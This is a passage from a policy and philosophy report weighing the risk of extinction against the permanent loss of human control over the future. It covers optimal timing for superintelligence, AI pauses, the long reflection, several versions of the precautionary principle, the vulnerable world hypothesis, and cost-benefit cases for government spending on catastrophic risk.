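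But the result can go the other way when people decide how much of their wealth to save. Spending is irreversible, because money spent today cannot be invested tomorrow. Expecting to learn which investments are good gives people a reason to save more, because each unit saved becomes more useful, but also a reason to save less, because they can reach the same standard of living later with less. Epstein shows that the net effect depends on relative risk aversion, α, which measures how quickly extra spending loses its value as people grow richer. Better information increases saving if α is below 1, reduces it if α is above 1, and makes no difference if α is 1.

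Suppose someone will spend their wealth over three periods. Money they save in the first period keeps its value, and money they save in the second has an equal chance of quadrupling or shrinking to a quarter. The table shows how much of it they should save in the first period.

| α | Will learn nothing before investing | Will learn the return before investing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71.9% | 73.8% |
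| 2 | 71.1% | 70.3% |

Humanity faces similar decisions about resources. A generation that expects its descendants to manage scarcity much better may reasonably leave them less coal or metal, even though nobody can put back what it uses.

Researchers disagree about how often such exceptions occur. Narain and colleagues argue that the case for flexibility holds much more widely than Epstein's work suggests, and that the real exceptions are special cases of little practical importance. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* also defends the effect but finds that it fails when people are reluctant to shift consumption between periods, as they are when α is high. The dispute matters more for decisions about how much of a resource to use than for adopting a permanent constitution, which is close to an all-or-nothing choice. Epstein's result supports flexibility for choices of that kind.

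### What delay costs

In a 2003 paper on "astronomical waste", Bostrom pointed out that stars burn unused while humanity delays settling space, so each year of delay may forgo an enormous number of lives. Yet those years are a tiny share of the time available. If the usable future lasts a billion years, a million-year delay would use up at most 0.1% of it, so the delay would be worth accepting if it reduced existential risk by more than 0.1 percentage points.

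A larger loss comes from the chance that something else destroys humanity in the meantime. If that risk is 0.1% per century, people could wait about 10,000 years before losing a tenth of the future's expected value, the loss assumed in the example. At Ord's estimate of one in six for this century, they would lose more than that within a hundred years. But part of Ord's estimate is risk from advanced AI, which would be lower during a pause in AI development.

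Delay looks much worse if only people alive today count. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses this assumption to ask when humanity should launch AI far more capable than people. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks such an AI could cure the diseases of old age. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without it and about 1,400 with it. Launching at once therefore raises average life expectancy unless the chance that the launch kills everyone is above 97%. Even with a 90% chance that everyone dies immediately, the average would be 140 years. If the AI added only 20 years of life, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 33%.

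He then asks how long to wait for safety research to reduce the danger. Suppose the risk from launching starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. People should keep waiting as long as they gain more from another year's added safety than they lose from the delay. The table applies this rule to Bostrom's perspective and to two versions of the long-term perspective, in which a successful launch would end the other risks.

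| What counts | Chance of missing the benefits, per year of waiting | Best time to wait |
|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 2.5% | About 9 years |
| The whole future, with other existential risks of one in six per century | 0.18% | About 32 years |
| The whole future, with other existential risks of 0.1% per century | 0.001% | About 81 years |

The longest wait is probably overstated, because safety research may not keep cutting the risk by a tenth for eighty years. Bostrom expects progress to be fastest just after the AI exists, when researchers can test the real system, and then slow. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to develop the AI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely.

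In Bostrom's models, people alive today who are old, ill or poor usually have more reason to want an early launch than those who are young and comfortable, who lose less by waiting. He also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström criticises Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI development, which he considers abhorrent in present circumstances. In a forum discussion of the paper, Bostrom said he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct view, though it might be one component of a better one. The disagreement over delay is therefore largely about whose interests count. Someone who gives future generations even modest weight should usually accept a longer pause than Bostrom's models recommend, if people will use the extra time well.

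Bostrom's own account of safety testing includes the same condition. He models a series of tests that a more dangerous AI is more likely to fail. The best policy is to launch early if the AI keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing. But he adds that tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing and able to change their decision based on the results. If they would launch anyway, q is zero and the time spent testing is wasted.

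### The long reflection

The most ambitious proposal for using the time is the long reflection that MacAskill and Ord favour. In *The Precipice*, Ord divides humanity's future into three stages. Humanity first reduces existential risk to a low level and keeps it there, then reflects on what future would be best, and finally tries to achieve it. Most people would go on with ordinary life during the reflection. Ord asks only that humanity be reasonably confident of its broad aim before each irreversible step, not that it settle every moral question.

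The proposal fits the economic argument well because it delays irreversible choices until people know more. In a million-year future, a 1,000-year reflection would sacrifice at most 0.1% of the future's total value, and much less if people lived well during it. The reflection would also start only after humanity had reduced the other risks, so waiting would no longer be especially dangerous.

It is less clear that reflection would increase q. Debate helps people only if they can hear unwelcome arguments and change what their governments do. Those who control schools, news and AI advisers could steer a long debate towards the answer they already prefer, and after several generations nobody would remember hearing anything else. Centuries of apparent agreement would then be weak evidence that the answer was right.

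The reflection is also hard to reach, because it requires states to give up many of the advantages they could gain from new technology or from settling space, and to trust their rivals to do the same. States that could keep such an agreement for a thousand years would already have much of the coordination that Bostrom hopes our descendants will achieve.

### Viatopia, one month at a time

*Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025) suggests taking small steps to reach "viatopia", MacAskill's term for a society on track to reach a nearly best future, whatever that turns out to be. Unlike a utopia, it does not require anyone to describe that future in advance.

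He considers the start of an intelligence explosion. The country leading in AI could stop developing the most advanced systems for one month, probably without losing its lead. By the end of the month its leaders might see that they needed another, and later several more. They would decide how long to wait based on what they had learned, with help from much better AI advisers, instead of committing today to a pause of decades.

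He also imagines the leading country inviting representatives of every nation to spend a month writing a constitution for the world after AGI. They would have to decide who owns resources in space and what rights AI systems have. If a month were too short, they could adopt a temporary constitution for a year and then renegotiate it. The process might take months, or thousands of years if people insisted on doing all the thinking themselves.

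In terms of the example, MacAskill wants to divide one long wait into many short ones. Suppose each month of waiting subtracts 0.1, and people can stop whenever they expect to learn too little from another month to justify that loss. They no longer have to know in advance whether q is above 31%, because they will get some idea in the first few months.

This works only if a little reflection makes people want more of it. MacAskill hopes that decision-makers who reflect briefly will realise how much they still don't know. They might equally conclude that the pause is letting a rival catch up. One commenter on his post contrasted this with a regime that entrenches itself in stages. The regime wants power throughout, so each stage gives it the means and the motive for the next. During a pause, people's motives may change, and nothing ensures that they will favour further reflection.

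Another commenter warned that people who oppose a long pause will resist a short one if they know its supporters hope to extend it. The commenter thought supporters should still be honest about that hope. They could make their honesty more credible by agreeing at the start what evidence would end the pause.

### Who would govern during the wait

Both proposals give somebody a great deal of power before anyone has decided how power should be shared. In MacAskill's example, the leading country decides when the pause ends and convenes the talks about what follows. Its lead lets it act alone and ignore an agreement it dislikes. Inviting every nation would only partly help, because about three quarters of the world's people live in autocracies by V-Dem's count, so many delegates would answer to rulers whom their citizens cannot replace.

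Suppose that, with probability t, either whoever governs during the wait seizes permanent power or the wait never ends, and that both outcomes are worth nothing. The expected value of waiting is then (1 − t)(58 + 32q), compared with 68 for committing now.

| Chance that people learn and act on it (q) | Value of waiting if nobody seizes power | Highest acceptable t |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90 | 24% |
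| 75% | 82 | 17% |
| 50% | 74 | 8% |
| 40% | 70.8 | 4% |
| 20% | 64.4 | None: commit now |

If people have an even chance of using the time well, a one-in-twelve chance of a permanent takeover is enough to cancel the benefit. The two chances are probably related, since a government strong enough to suppress criticism makes people less likely to use the time well and a permanent takeover more likely.

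Temporary power has sometimes ended on time and sometimes not. For about three centuries the Romans appointed dictators in emergencies, usually for no more than six months, and the dictators gave up their powers. Then Sulla took the office with no time limit, and Caesar later made himself dictator for life. The earlier dictators faced rivals and institutions that could hold them to the rules, but an interim authority that controlled the most advanced AI might face neither.

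Short terms give people more chances to remove a bad authority, but they also require more renewals, and somebody might manipulate any one of them. If each renewal carries a 1% chance of capture, the total risk over ten years is about 70% with monthly renewals and 10% with annual ones. But annual terms also give an authority a full year to entrench itself between renewals. A commenter on MacAskill's post saw a similar danger in the temporary constitutions. A settlement that binds the world for a month, then a year, then longer looks much like gradual lock-in, even if each step was first meant to allow more time for debate.

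The wait could become permanent even without a tyrant. Officials whose jobs depend on it might always find a reason to extend it for another year, and people might come to fear any irreversible step. If the wait kept humanity from ever reaching technological maturity, it would be a form of existential catastrophe that Bostrom calls permanent stagnation. He compares humanity to a rocket in midair, which could stay up longer by burning just enough fuel to hover but would still crash when the fuel ran out.

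An expiry date helps with this problem but creates another. If a ban on irreversible acts lapses unless a large majority renews it, an impatient minority can end it too early by blocking renewal, and might claim other star systems the next day. If the ban continues until a majority repeals it, it may outlast the reasons for it. States could keep the ban in force until a majority lifted it, but require the body enforcing it to hand over its powers on a fixed date to successors it did not choose.

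## The precautionary principle when precautions are dangerous too

A ban on irreversible acts is a precaution, but the body that enforces it could itself become a danger. Governments have faced milder forms of this problem since the 1980s, when they began to write a precautionary principle into environmental treaties. The principle is a family of rules that call for protection against serious harm before scientists have established the harm. The rules differ in what triggers them and what they require. Some would protect human control over the future, while others would have governments give it up to avoid extinction.

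### Rio, Wingspread and the burden of proof

Under Principle 15 of the 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, a government facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty as its reason for delaying cost-effective measures to protect the environment. The same reasoning could apply to politics. An extended Principle 15 would cover both the thirty-year tyranny, because the damage would be serious, and the 5% order, because the damage would be irreversible.

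Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration would give a government little help in deciding what to do. Suppose officials suspect that a new surveillance system could keep a ruling party in power forever. Under the principle they should not wait for proof, but they still have to choose between banning the system, restricting it and monitoring its use. Because the principle calls for "cost-effective" measures, they also have to consider what each choice would cost.

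The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* contrasts this with a stronger version, which about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists drew up at a 1998 conference at Wingspread in Wisconsin. The Wingspread statement puts the burden of proof on people who propose an activity, who must show that it is safe to some agreed standard, though not with absolute certainty. This affects what people find out, because a firm that must show its product is safe will look for dangers, while one that may sell it until somebody proves harm has a reason not to look.

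If the statement applied to losses of control, a ministry that wanted to automate its police would have to show that the system could not help a few people hold on to power. That would be useful, because the ministry knows more about the system than anyone else. But the founders of an international inspectorate meant to prevent war would bear the same burden, while its opponents would have nothing to prove. The statement's call for open, informed and democratic decisions suits losses of control better, because such procedures are among the things a government would be trying to protect.

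The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that versions this strong are "literally paralyzing". Regulation and inaction both carry risks, so a rule against taking risks forbids both.

### Choosing the best worst case

Some philosophers interpret precaution as maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. To use maximin, people must rank the possible outcomes but don't need to estimate their probabilities, which is attractive when nobody knows the odds. But it can lead to absurd choices. If one option is worth either 6 or 7 and another is worth either 5 or 15, maximin favors the first, even if the second has only a 1% chance of being worth 5.

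Maximin does not protect human control when extinction is also possible. The world government in MacAskill and Assadi's example would prevent terrorists from killing everyone but permanently reduce the future's value. The worst case is extinction without the government and a less valuable future with it, so maximin favours the government whether the chance of extinction is 1% or one in a billion, and whether the future would lose 5% of its value or 80%.

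A related rule, minimax regret, compares each outcome with the best people could have achieved in the same circumstances. The shortfall is called regret, and the rule selects the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. If extinction is worth 0 and the best future is worth 1, accepting a government that destroys 5% of that value leads to a regret of at most 0.05, while refusing it could lead to a regret of 0.95. Minimax regret therefore also selects the government. It would select refusal only if the government destroyed more than half of the future's value, so it wouldn't protect people against most of the losses this report calls non-existential.

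Bostrom rejected maximin because some risk of extinction remains whatever people do. His example is vacuum decay, a physical process that might already have begun in a remote galaxy and could destroy the Earth without warning.

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a restricted form of maximin. It applies only under four conditions:

1. People cannot estimate the probabilities of the outcomes, or can do so only very unreliably.
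2. They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes are realistic.

The fourth condition might exclude vacuum decay, but nuclear war and engineered pandemics are realistic, and some risk of them would remain under almost any policy. Gardiner's rule therefore works best for precautions that sacrifice little and have no effect on extinction risk. One example is requiring two independent officials to approve every order to an automated police force, which might delay a response by a few minutes in an emergency but would make a coup harder. The 5% order fits the rule less well, since many people would find a future with 95% of its possible value acceptable.

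In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel objects that conditions like Gardiner's make the decision easy. When a precaution requires almost no sacrifice and its absence could be disastrous, many rules recommend it, so their agreement gives little guidance about harder cases. *There is no core to precaution* also disputes Gardiner's approach, arguing that the varied precautions people take in navigation match our intuitions better than any single formula. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, discusses a more radical objection by Martin Peterson, who argued on mathematical grounds that the precautionary principle is incoherent when stated precisely as a decision rule.

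### Irreversible harm, catastrophic harm and ruin

Sunstein objected to strong versions of the precautionary principle, but *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) proposed two narrower ones. Under the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is should spend resources to keep the option of preventing it later. This is the reasoning behind option value. Under the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, they should take special precautions against the worst scenarios.

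The principle for irreversible harm covers the 5% order, however mild it seems in any one century, but not a tyranny that eventually falls. The principle for catastrophic harm covers that tyranny if enough people suffer or die under it, and covers the 5% order only if regulators add up the loss over the whole future. Together the two principles cover most losses of control, but they also cover extinction, which is both irreversible and catastrophic. If keeping the option of preventing extinction requires a permanent world government, people must give up the option of living without one.

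Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) propose a stricter rule in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. They hold that nobody should take an action suspected of risking severe harm to public health or the environment worldwide unless scientists are nearly certain that it is safe. They confine the rule to particular kinds of danger so that it doesn't forbid everything. For example, they apply it to genetically modified organisms but consider the harm from nuclear energy comparatively limited and better understood.

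They base the rule on "ruin" problems, in which a system may fail completely. If an action has a 1% chance of causing ruin and people take it 100 times, the chance of ruin is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

No success along the way can compensate for ruin, because nothing remains afterwards to benefit.

Non-existential losses of control do not fit this argument well, because the danger accumulates only for tyrannies that nobody can remove. Suppose a free world has a 1% chance per decade of falling under a tyranny. If every tyranny is permanent, the chance that one is in power after 100 decades is 63%. If each tyranny has a 30% chance per decade of falling, that chance is only about 3%. If one tyranny in ten is permanent and the rest can fall, the chance that a permanent one has taken over is about 9%.

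Repeated risks of permanent but partial loss add up, though much more slowly than repeated risks of ruin. If each of 100 risky actions has a 1% chance of removing 5% of the future's remaining value, the expected total loss is about 5%. That is a good reason to avoid such actions, but it does not justify demanding near-certainty of safety regardless of what must be given up.

The risks of precautions can also accumulate. Suppose humanity faces a new threat every decade with a 1% chance of killing everyone, and emergency rule would remove each threat but have a 0.5% chance of becoming permanent. Over 100 decades, the chance of extinction is 63% without emergency rule, and the chance of permanent emergency rule is 39% if it is imposed each time. Both are far above what a demand for near-certainty would allow. Taleb and colleagues apply their principle to actions, so it would count against imposing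 emergency rule but not against leaving the threats alone, even though leaving them alone is more likely to end in disaster in this example.

The table shows how each version of the principle, if extended to politics, would apply to a tyranny that falls after thirty years and to an order that makes every century 5% worse.

| Version | Thirty-year tyranny | Permanent 5% loss |
|---|---|---|
| Principle 15 | Covered, as serious damage | Covered, as irreversible damage |
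| Wingspread statement | Covered, if an activity threatens to cause it | Covered, though the threat may be hard to notice |
| Maximin | Covered only if nothing worse is possible | Covered only if nothing worse is possible |
| Gardiner's restricted maximin | Covered if his four conditions hold | Doubtful, because people may find it acceptable |
| Irreversible harm | Not covered | Covered |
| Catastrophic harm | Covered if the suffering is great enough | Covered only if the loss over all time counts |
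| Ruin | Not covered | Not covered, because the loss is not total |

Principle 15 has the broadest scope but requires the least. The ruin argument, which requires the most, covers neither loss, though it would cover both if either had a substantial chance of becoming an existential catastrophe.

### A world that needs policing

The conflict between survival and control is sharpest in the vulnerable world hypothesis, which Bostrom published in 2019. It develops his comparison of invention to drawing balls from an urn. He suggests that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

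- States cannot watch people closely enough to reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when states believe their vital interests are at stake.
- People and states have very diverse motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom describes four types of vulnerability. With "easy nukes", individuals or small groups can make weapons of mass destruction. With a "safe first strike", a powerful state can destroy its rivals without fear of retaliation, and may attack because it fears that they will. In the third, which resembles a worse form of global warming, many people each do something slightly harmful and the total effect is devastating. In the fourth, the danger is hidden until somebody triggers it. He calls this "surprising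 strangelets", after a hypothetical form of matter that a physics experiment might create. Before the first nuclear test, for example, physicists had to work out whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere.

He considers two main remedies, preventive policing and global governance. Policing would protect against easy nukes, and global governance would prevent states from striking first or continuing to do cumulative damage. A hidden danger is harder to police, because nobody knows in advance what to forbid.

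Preventive policing would have to be almost perfect. If one person in a million wanted to use an easily made doomsday weapon, there would be about 8,000 such people worldwide. Even if the police had a 99.9% chance of stopping each of them, at least one would almost certainly succeed. To keep the total risk below 1%, each person's chance of escaping detection could be no more than about one in 800,000. A system that sensitive would probably accuse many innocent people. If it wrongly flagged only one person in a thousand, it would flag 8 million.

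This explains why Bostrom imagines such extreme surveillance. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) describe his "freedom tags", devices with cameras and microphones that everyone would have to wear. Officials called freedom officers would monitor the tags and could send police or drones to intervene, while AI would monitor the officers.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is about devastation, which is less severe than existential catastrophe. According to the forum post *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it is at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. Today 15% would be about 1.2 billion people. Anyone alive now has overwhelming reason to prevent that, but humanity could probably recover.

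The long-term case for a permanent remedy therefore depends on what would follow the devastation. Suppose the devastation has a 2% chance of leading to an existential catastrophe. Preventing it once would then save 2% of the future's expected value, which would not justify a world order that permanently reduces that value by 5%. If the technology remained available and devastation would otherwise happen three times, the chance of existential catastrophe would be almost 6%, and the same world order would be worth accepting.

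Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, and he does not claim that the world should set up such a system at once even if it is. He warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, allow an intolerant majority to impose its views, and make people afraid to say anything unusual. A world government would be a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology or interest group captured it, it might never permit the political experiments that could reveal a better system. He adds that building the means of "turnkey totalitarianism" is risky even if the builders never intend to use them.

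### Caplan's estimate

The economist Bryan Caplan tried to quantify the opposite danger in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), a chapter in a book on global catastrophic risks. He gave a 5% probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of countries does not fall, and rises to 25% if it falls to one.

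In Caplan's account, a diversity of states is the best protection against tyranny, but in Bostrom's it is part of what makes the world vulnerable. Independent countries provide examples of other ways to live, places of refuge, and rivals that no single regime can control. They also compete for weapons and refuse to let each other's inspectors in.

Caplan's figures imply that moving to a single world government raises the chance of lasting totalitarianism by 24.9 percentage points. The table shows how much extinction risk the government would have to remove to offset this. It assumes a million-year future in which life under totalitarianism is worth nothing and a world government that stays free does no harm.

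| How long totalitarianism lasts | Extinction risk the government must remove |
|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.025 percentage points |
| 1,000 years in nine cases out of ten, otherwise forever | 2.5 percentage points |
| Forever | 24.9 percentage points |

The answer varies a thousandfold depending on how long the regime lasts. Caplan's estimate doesn't specify this, since he asked only whether a regime would last a thousand years or more. A thousand years of it would be terrible for the people who lived through it, but that is only 0.1% of a million-year future.

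His probabilities are also guesses, as he acknowledged, and the two conditional figures may not measure the effect of a world government. If only one country remained, it might have conquered the rest, and a conqueror is more likely than most rulers to be totalitarian. A voluntary federation with a narrow mandate might be much safer than the 25% suggests, but it might also be too weak to stop a determined state from building a forbidden weapon.

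Measures that protect human control can increase the risk of extinction. Giving many groups access to a powerful technology prevents any one of them from monopolising it, but increases the number that could misuse it. If each group has a 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the annual risk is 0.5% with five groups and almost 10% with a hundred.

### When the response does the harm

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp use the term "response risk" for the possibility that attempts to prevent a catastrophe will themselves do harm. They draw on the study of climate change and natural disasters, where researchers include the effects of responses when they assess risk. They think research on existential risk is especially prone to response risk, because people who believe the whole future is at stake can justify almost any measure.

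They worry most about what they call the "Stomp Reflex", in which governments use a crisis to extend their own authority. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and its provisions still support much of the country's surveillance. Emergency powers also helped to turn the Weimar Republic into the Nazi state.

Nuclear weapons provide the closest precedent for a response to an existential threat. The prospect of sudden war led the United States to give the president sole authority to launch a nuclear attack. It also led to unprecedented secrecy in the armed forces and intelligence agencies. Cremer and Kemp argue that the country became less democratic and not necessarily safer. The second part of that claim is hard to test because nobody knows how likely nuclear war would have been under a different system. But their example shows how a temporary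 fear can produce a lasting transfer of power, since presidents kept this authority after the Cold War ended.

Cremer and Kemp also cite a study which found that more people died in natural disasters when governments used more emergency powers, after controlling for the size and severity of the disaster. The result fits their view that officials panic more than the public does. However, governments may use more powers when a disaster is going badly in ways that measures of severity miss, so the correlation may partly reflect worse disasters rather than harm caused by the powers.

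They doubt that Bostrom's remedy of mass surveillance would work, because they know of little or no evidence that it has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. The groups most capable of creating dangerous technologies, such as powerful states and large technology firms, also tend to control the surveillance. They would rather stop the technologies themselves. Bostrom considers that unrealistic and extremely costly, but they point to a 1976 treaty against the military use of weather modification, which the United States had tried in Vietnam. Research on such weapons seems to have declined after the treaty.

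The treaty is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about harder cases. Weather modification gave armies only a modest advantage, while a technology that allowed a safe first strike might decide a war. A ban on such a technology would need inspectors, and if individuals could develop it at home, enforcing the ban would require much of the policing that Cremer and Kemp want to avoid. Their criticism is strongest against measures with speculative benefits and familiar harms.

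### Can a consistency test settle the conflict?

Steel offers the most developed answer to the charge that precaution forbids everything. His interpretation has three parts. Uncertainty should not be a reason for inaction in the face of serious threats. Any particular version of the principle must specify a harm, a standard of evidence and a precaution. And the precaution must be proportional to the threat, which means that it has to satisfy two tests:

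- Consistency: the version of the principle that justifies a precaution must not also recommend against it.
- Efficiency: among the precautions that pass the consistency test, people should prefer the less costly.

Steel uses pre-emptive war as an example. If no version of the precautionary principle could consistently recommend the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, then the principle could not justify it. Anyone who argues for war because an enemy might cause mass deaths has to ask whether the war might cause them too.

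Steel rejects several simpler solutions. Some philosophers would ignore dangers for which there is too little evidence, but there may be enough evidence for a precaution's dangers too. Per Sandin suggested judging a precaution only in relation to the danger that prompted it. Antibiotics prescribed before surgery, for example, would be judged only in relation to the surgical infection they are meant to prevent. Steel replies that it makes no sense to ignore the resistant bacteria that widespread prescribing could produce. Others say that a duty not to cause harm outweighs a duty to prevent it. Steel answers that a government acts when it imposes a regulation, so it would be causing any harm that resulted.

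For worldwide surveillance, the result of the consistency test depends on which harms the principle covers.

| Harm that triggers precaution | Result for worldwide surveillance |
|---|---|
| Extinction only | Passes, unless surveillance could itself lead to extinction |
| Permanent loss of control only | Has no justification, and may itself be forbidden |
| Either | Fails if there is enough evidence that surveillance could lead to permanent tyranny |

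People disagree about surveillance largely because they disagree about which of these harms matter. Someone who has already decided that only extinction counts will find the test easy to pass, and the test gives them no reason to reconsider.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steel chooses a version of the precautionary principle by setting a safety target, then selecting the least demanding standard of evidence that produces consistent recommendations. If the target includes both avoiding extinction and keeping control, one can raise the standard until only one of the two dangers meets it. But that favours the better-documented danger, which may be the smaller. A well-documented 0.1% chance of extinction could then take priority over a poorly documented 10% chance of permanently losing half of the future's value, although the second expected loss is fifty times as large.

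The consistency test is more useful for encouraging people to look for other precautions. A law requiring companies to check orders for synthetic DNA could make a deliberate pandemic less likely without giving anyone the means to rule the world, so it would pass even if both harms counted. When no adequate precaution passes, people can only compare the two risks.

The comparison does not always require exact probabilities. Suppose that a permanent takeover would destroy half of the future's value, and that an international inspectorate would reduce extinction risk by 0.4 percentage points but increase the chance of a takeover by 0.05 to 0.5 points. The table gives each policy's effects as percentages of the future's expected value.

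| Policy | Gain from lower extinction risk | Loss from higher takeover risk | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate | 0.4 | 0.025 to 0.25 | Gain of 0.15 to 0.375 |
| Worldwide surveillance | 1 | 0.5 to 2.5 | Between a gain of 0.5 and a loss of 1.5 |

On the figures used here, surveillance would reduce extinction risk by one percentage point and increase the chance of a takeover by one to five points. The inspectorate is worth having anywhere in its range of estimates, while surveillance might be much better or much worse than doing nothing. A cautious government could reasonably begin with the inspectorate and try to learn more about the dangers of surveillance. If terrorism posed a 10% extinction risk and surveillance removed all of it, surveillance would be worth having anywhere in the same range of takeover risk. Precaution can help a government decide what to do when its estimates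 are vague, but the government still has to estimate both dangers.

### Measures that reduce both risks

Some policies would make both extinction and a loss of control less likely. For example, governments can regulate scarce materials and equipment instead of watching everyone. Few facilities can produce fissile material, so inspectors can monitor those and leave most people alone. Checking orders for synthetic DNA works the same way. This approach fails when a dangerous technology no longer depends on anything scarce, as in Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, or if laboratories can make the DNA themselves with cheap machines.

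Better defences against disasters also reduce the demand for emergency powers. A country that can detect a new disease in its sewage, clean the air in its buildings and make vaccines quickly has less reason to confine people to their homes or postpone elections. Stored food would help after a nuclear war or a volcanic eruption. But these defences could not prevent a first strike, and health monitoring could become intrusive if officials traced results to individual households.

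Another approach is to divide authority over dangerous systems. If several people had to approve a nuclear launch, one person's error or ambition would be less likely to cause a war. Bostrom suggests "structured transparency" for surveillance, in which a system would run only with the permission of several independent parties and would give each official only the information needed for a legitimate purpose. If each of three parties has a 10% chance of agreeing to an abuse, and they decide independently, the chance that all three agree is 0.1%. If the same political leader appoints all three, the chance may be close to 10%. Requiring more approvals also makes it more likely that someone will block a justified response or that approval will come too late.

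Agreements to avoid war between great powers could reduce extinction risk and deprive leaders of a common excuse for emergency rule. But they may also protect the governments that sign them. Two dictators who no longer feared each other could spend less on weapons and more on controlling their subjects.

Cremer and Kemp's main safeguard is democratic oversight. They want citizens' assemblies to consider policies meant to reduce extreme risks before governments adopt them. They argue that groups with diverse ways of thinking make better judgements, and that voters are unlikely to accept policies that could kill a large share of them. They also cite evidence that democracies prevent famines and make war less likely.

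These arguments have limits. The United States was a democracy when it adopted both the Patriot Act and its system of nuclear command. Voters have good reason to avoid dangers to themselves, but people living a thousand years from now cannot vote, and neither can the foreigners who would bear much of the risk. An assembly also can't discuss every detail of a biological weapon in public without helping someone build one. It could still decide how much surveillance people will accept, for how long and under whose supervision, and leave the technical details to specialists who answer to it.

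None of these measures would be enough if anyone could make a weapon at home that killed billions of people. Governments might then have to accept some danger of tyranny to reduce the danger of extinction. The danger of tyranny would be smaller if they had already divided control over the police and the armed forces, because leaders have little reason to accept new limits on their power once an emergency has begun.

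## What governments could justify and do

A donor who wants to do as much good as possible can give to whatever cause looks best. A government also needs reasons that its citizens could accept, because it spends money they have to pay, enforces its rules with police and courts, and answers to voters who may not care much about the distant future. This holds even if protecting human control would do more good than any other use of the money.

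### Spending that needs no longtermism

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that the usual longtermist case would require more than a democracy can accept. If it would be an overwhelming loss for future generations never to exist, even a tiny reduction in existential risk justifies almost any sacrifice today. A government that believed this might pay researchers not to work on slightly risky technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents are permanently cut off from everyone else and trained to rebuild civilisation after a catastrophe. It would have to raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks, and most voters would stop supporting it.

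Shulman and Thornley think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies far more spending on preventing catastrophes than governments now undertake. Their calculation for the United States covers disasters that kill at least 5 billion people, and it has four steps:

1. Using Ord's estimates, they put the risk of such a disaster from nuclear war, engineered pandemics or AI at about 17% over the next century, or 1.85% over the next decade. The average American then has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.
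2. They list measures such as prototype vaccines, monitoring wastewater for new diseases, stronger nuclear inspections and research on AI safety. They expect these to cost less than $400 billion over ten years.
3. They assume that the measures would lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives in expectation.
4. They value each life at $7 million, the lowest figure in the range that the US Department of Transportation uses, for a total of $1.27 trillion. The benefit might come only at the end of the decade, so they discount it by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion.

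The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions, if the programme costs the full $400 billion.

| Assumptions | Benefit | Benefit per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious, as above | $646 billion | $1.60 |
| Cautious, counting only Americans alive today | $517 billion | $1.30 |
| Risk falls by 0.5 points, otherwise cautious | $3.2 trillion | $8 |
| Risk falls by 0.5 points, $11.8 million per life, 3% discount rate | $8.05 trillion | $20 |

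The reduction of 0.1 percentage points is the least well supported number. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge number of worlds like ours and judging it plausible that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. On the cautious assumptions, the programme breaks even if it reduces the risk by about 0.06 points, a thirtieth of the risk they estimate for the decade. The case for preventing pandemics is firmer, because pandemics as bad as COVID-19 have occurred about once a century. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, so reducing the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 points would be worth up to $32 billion a year.

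They also expect this policy to reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strict longtermist policy would. The measures that reduce it most are also cheap ways to save lives, and further measures add less and less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered disease spreads widely and, if it does, a 10% chance that it causes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Halving either chance removes half a percentage point, but then halving the other removes only a quarter of a point.

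### Losses that kill nobody

This method puts a price on deaths, so it gives little weight to a loss of self-government. Suppose a programme would lower the chance of a permanent American dictatorship by one percentage point, and the dictatorship would kill 50,000 people. The programme would save 500 lives in expectation, worth $3.5 billion at $7 million each. If the dictators took power without killing anyone, the calculated benefit would be zero. The method would also assign no cost to the order that makes every century 5% worse, unless analysts found some other way to price the harm.

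Some spending that prevents deaths would also protect human control over the future. Research that stops AI systems from killing people may also stop them from taking power, and a government that prevents a pandemic has less reason to declare an emergency. Counting the loss of control separately from deaths matters most for measures that save few lives, such as limits on who may command an automated police force.

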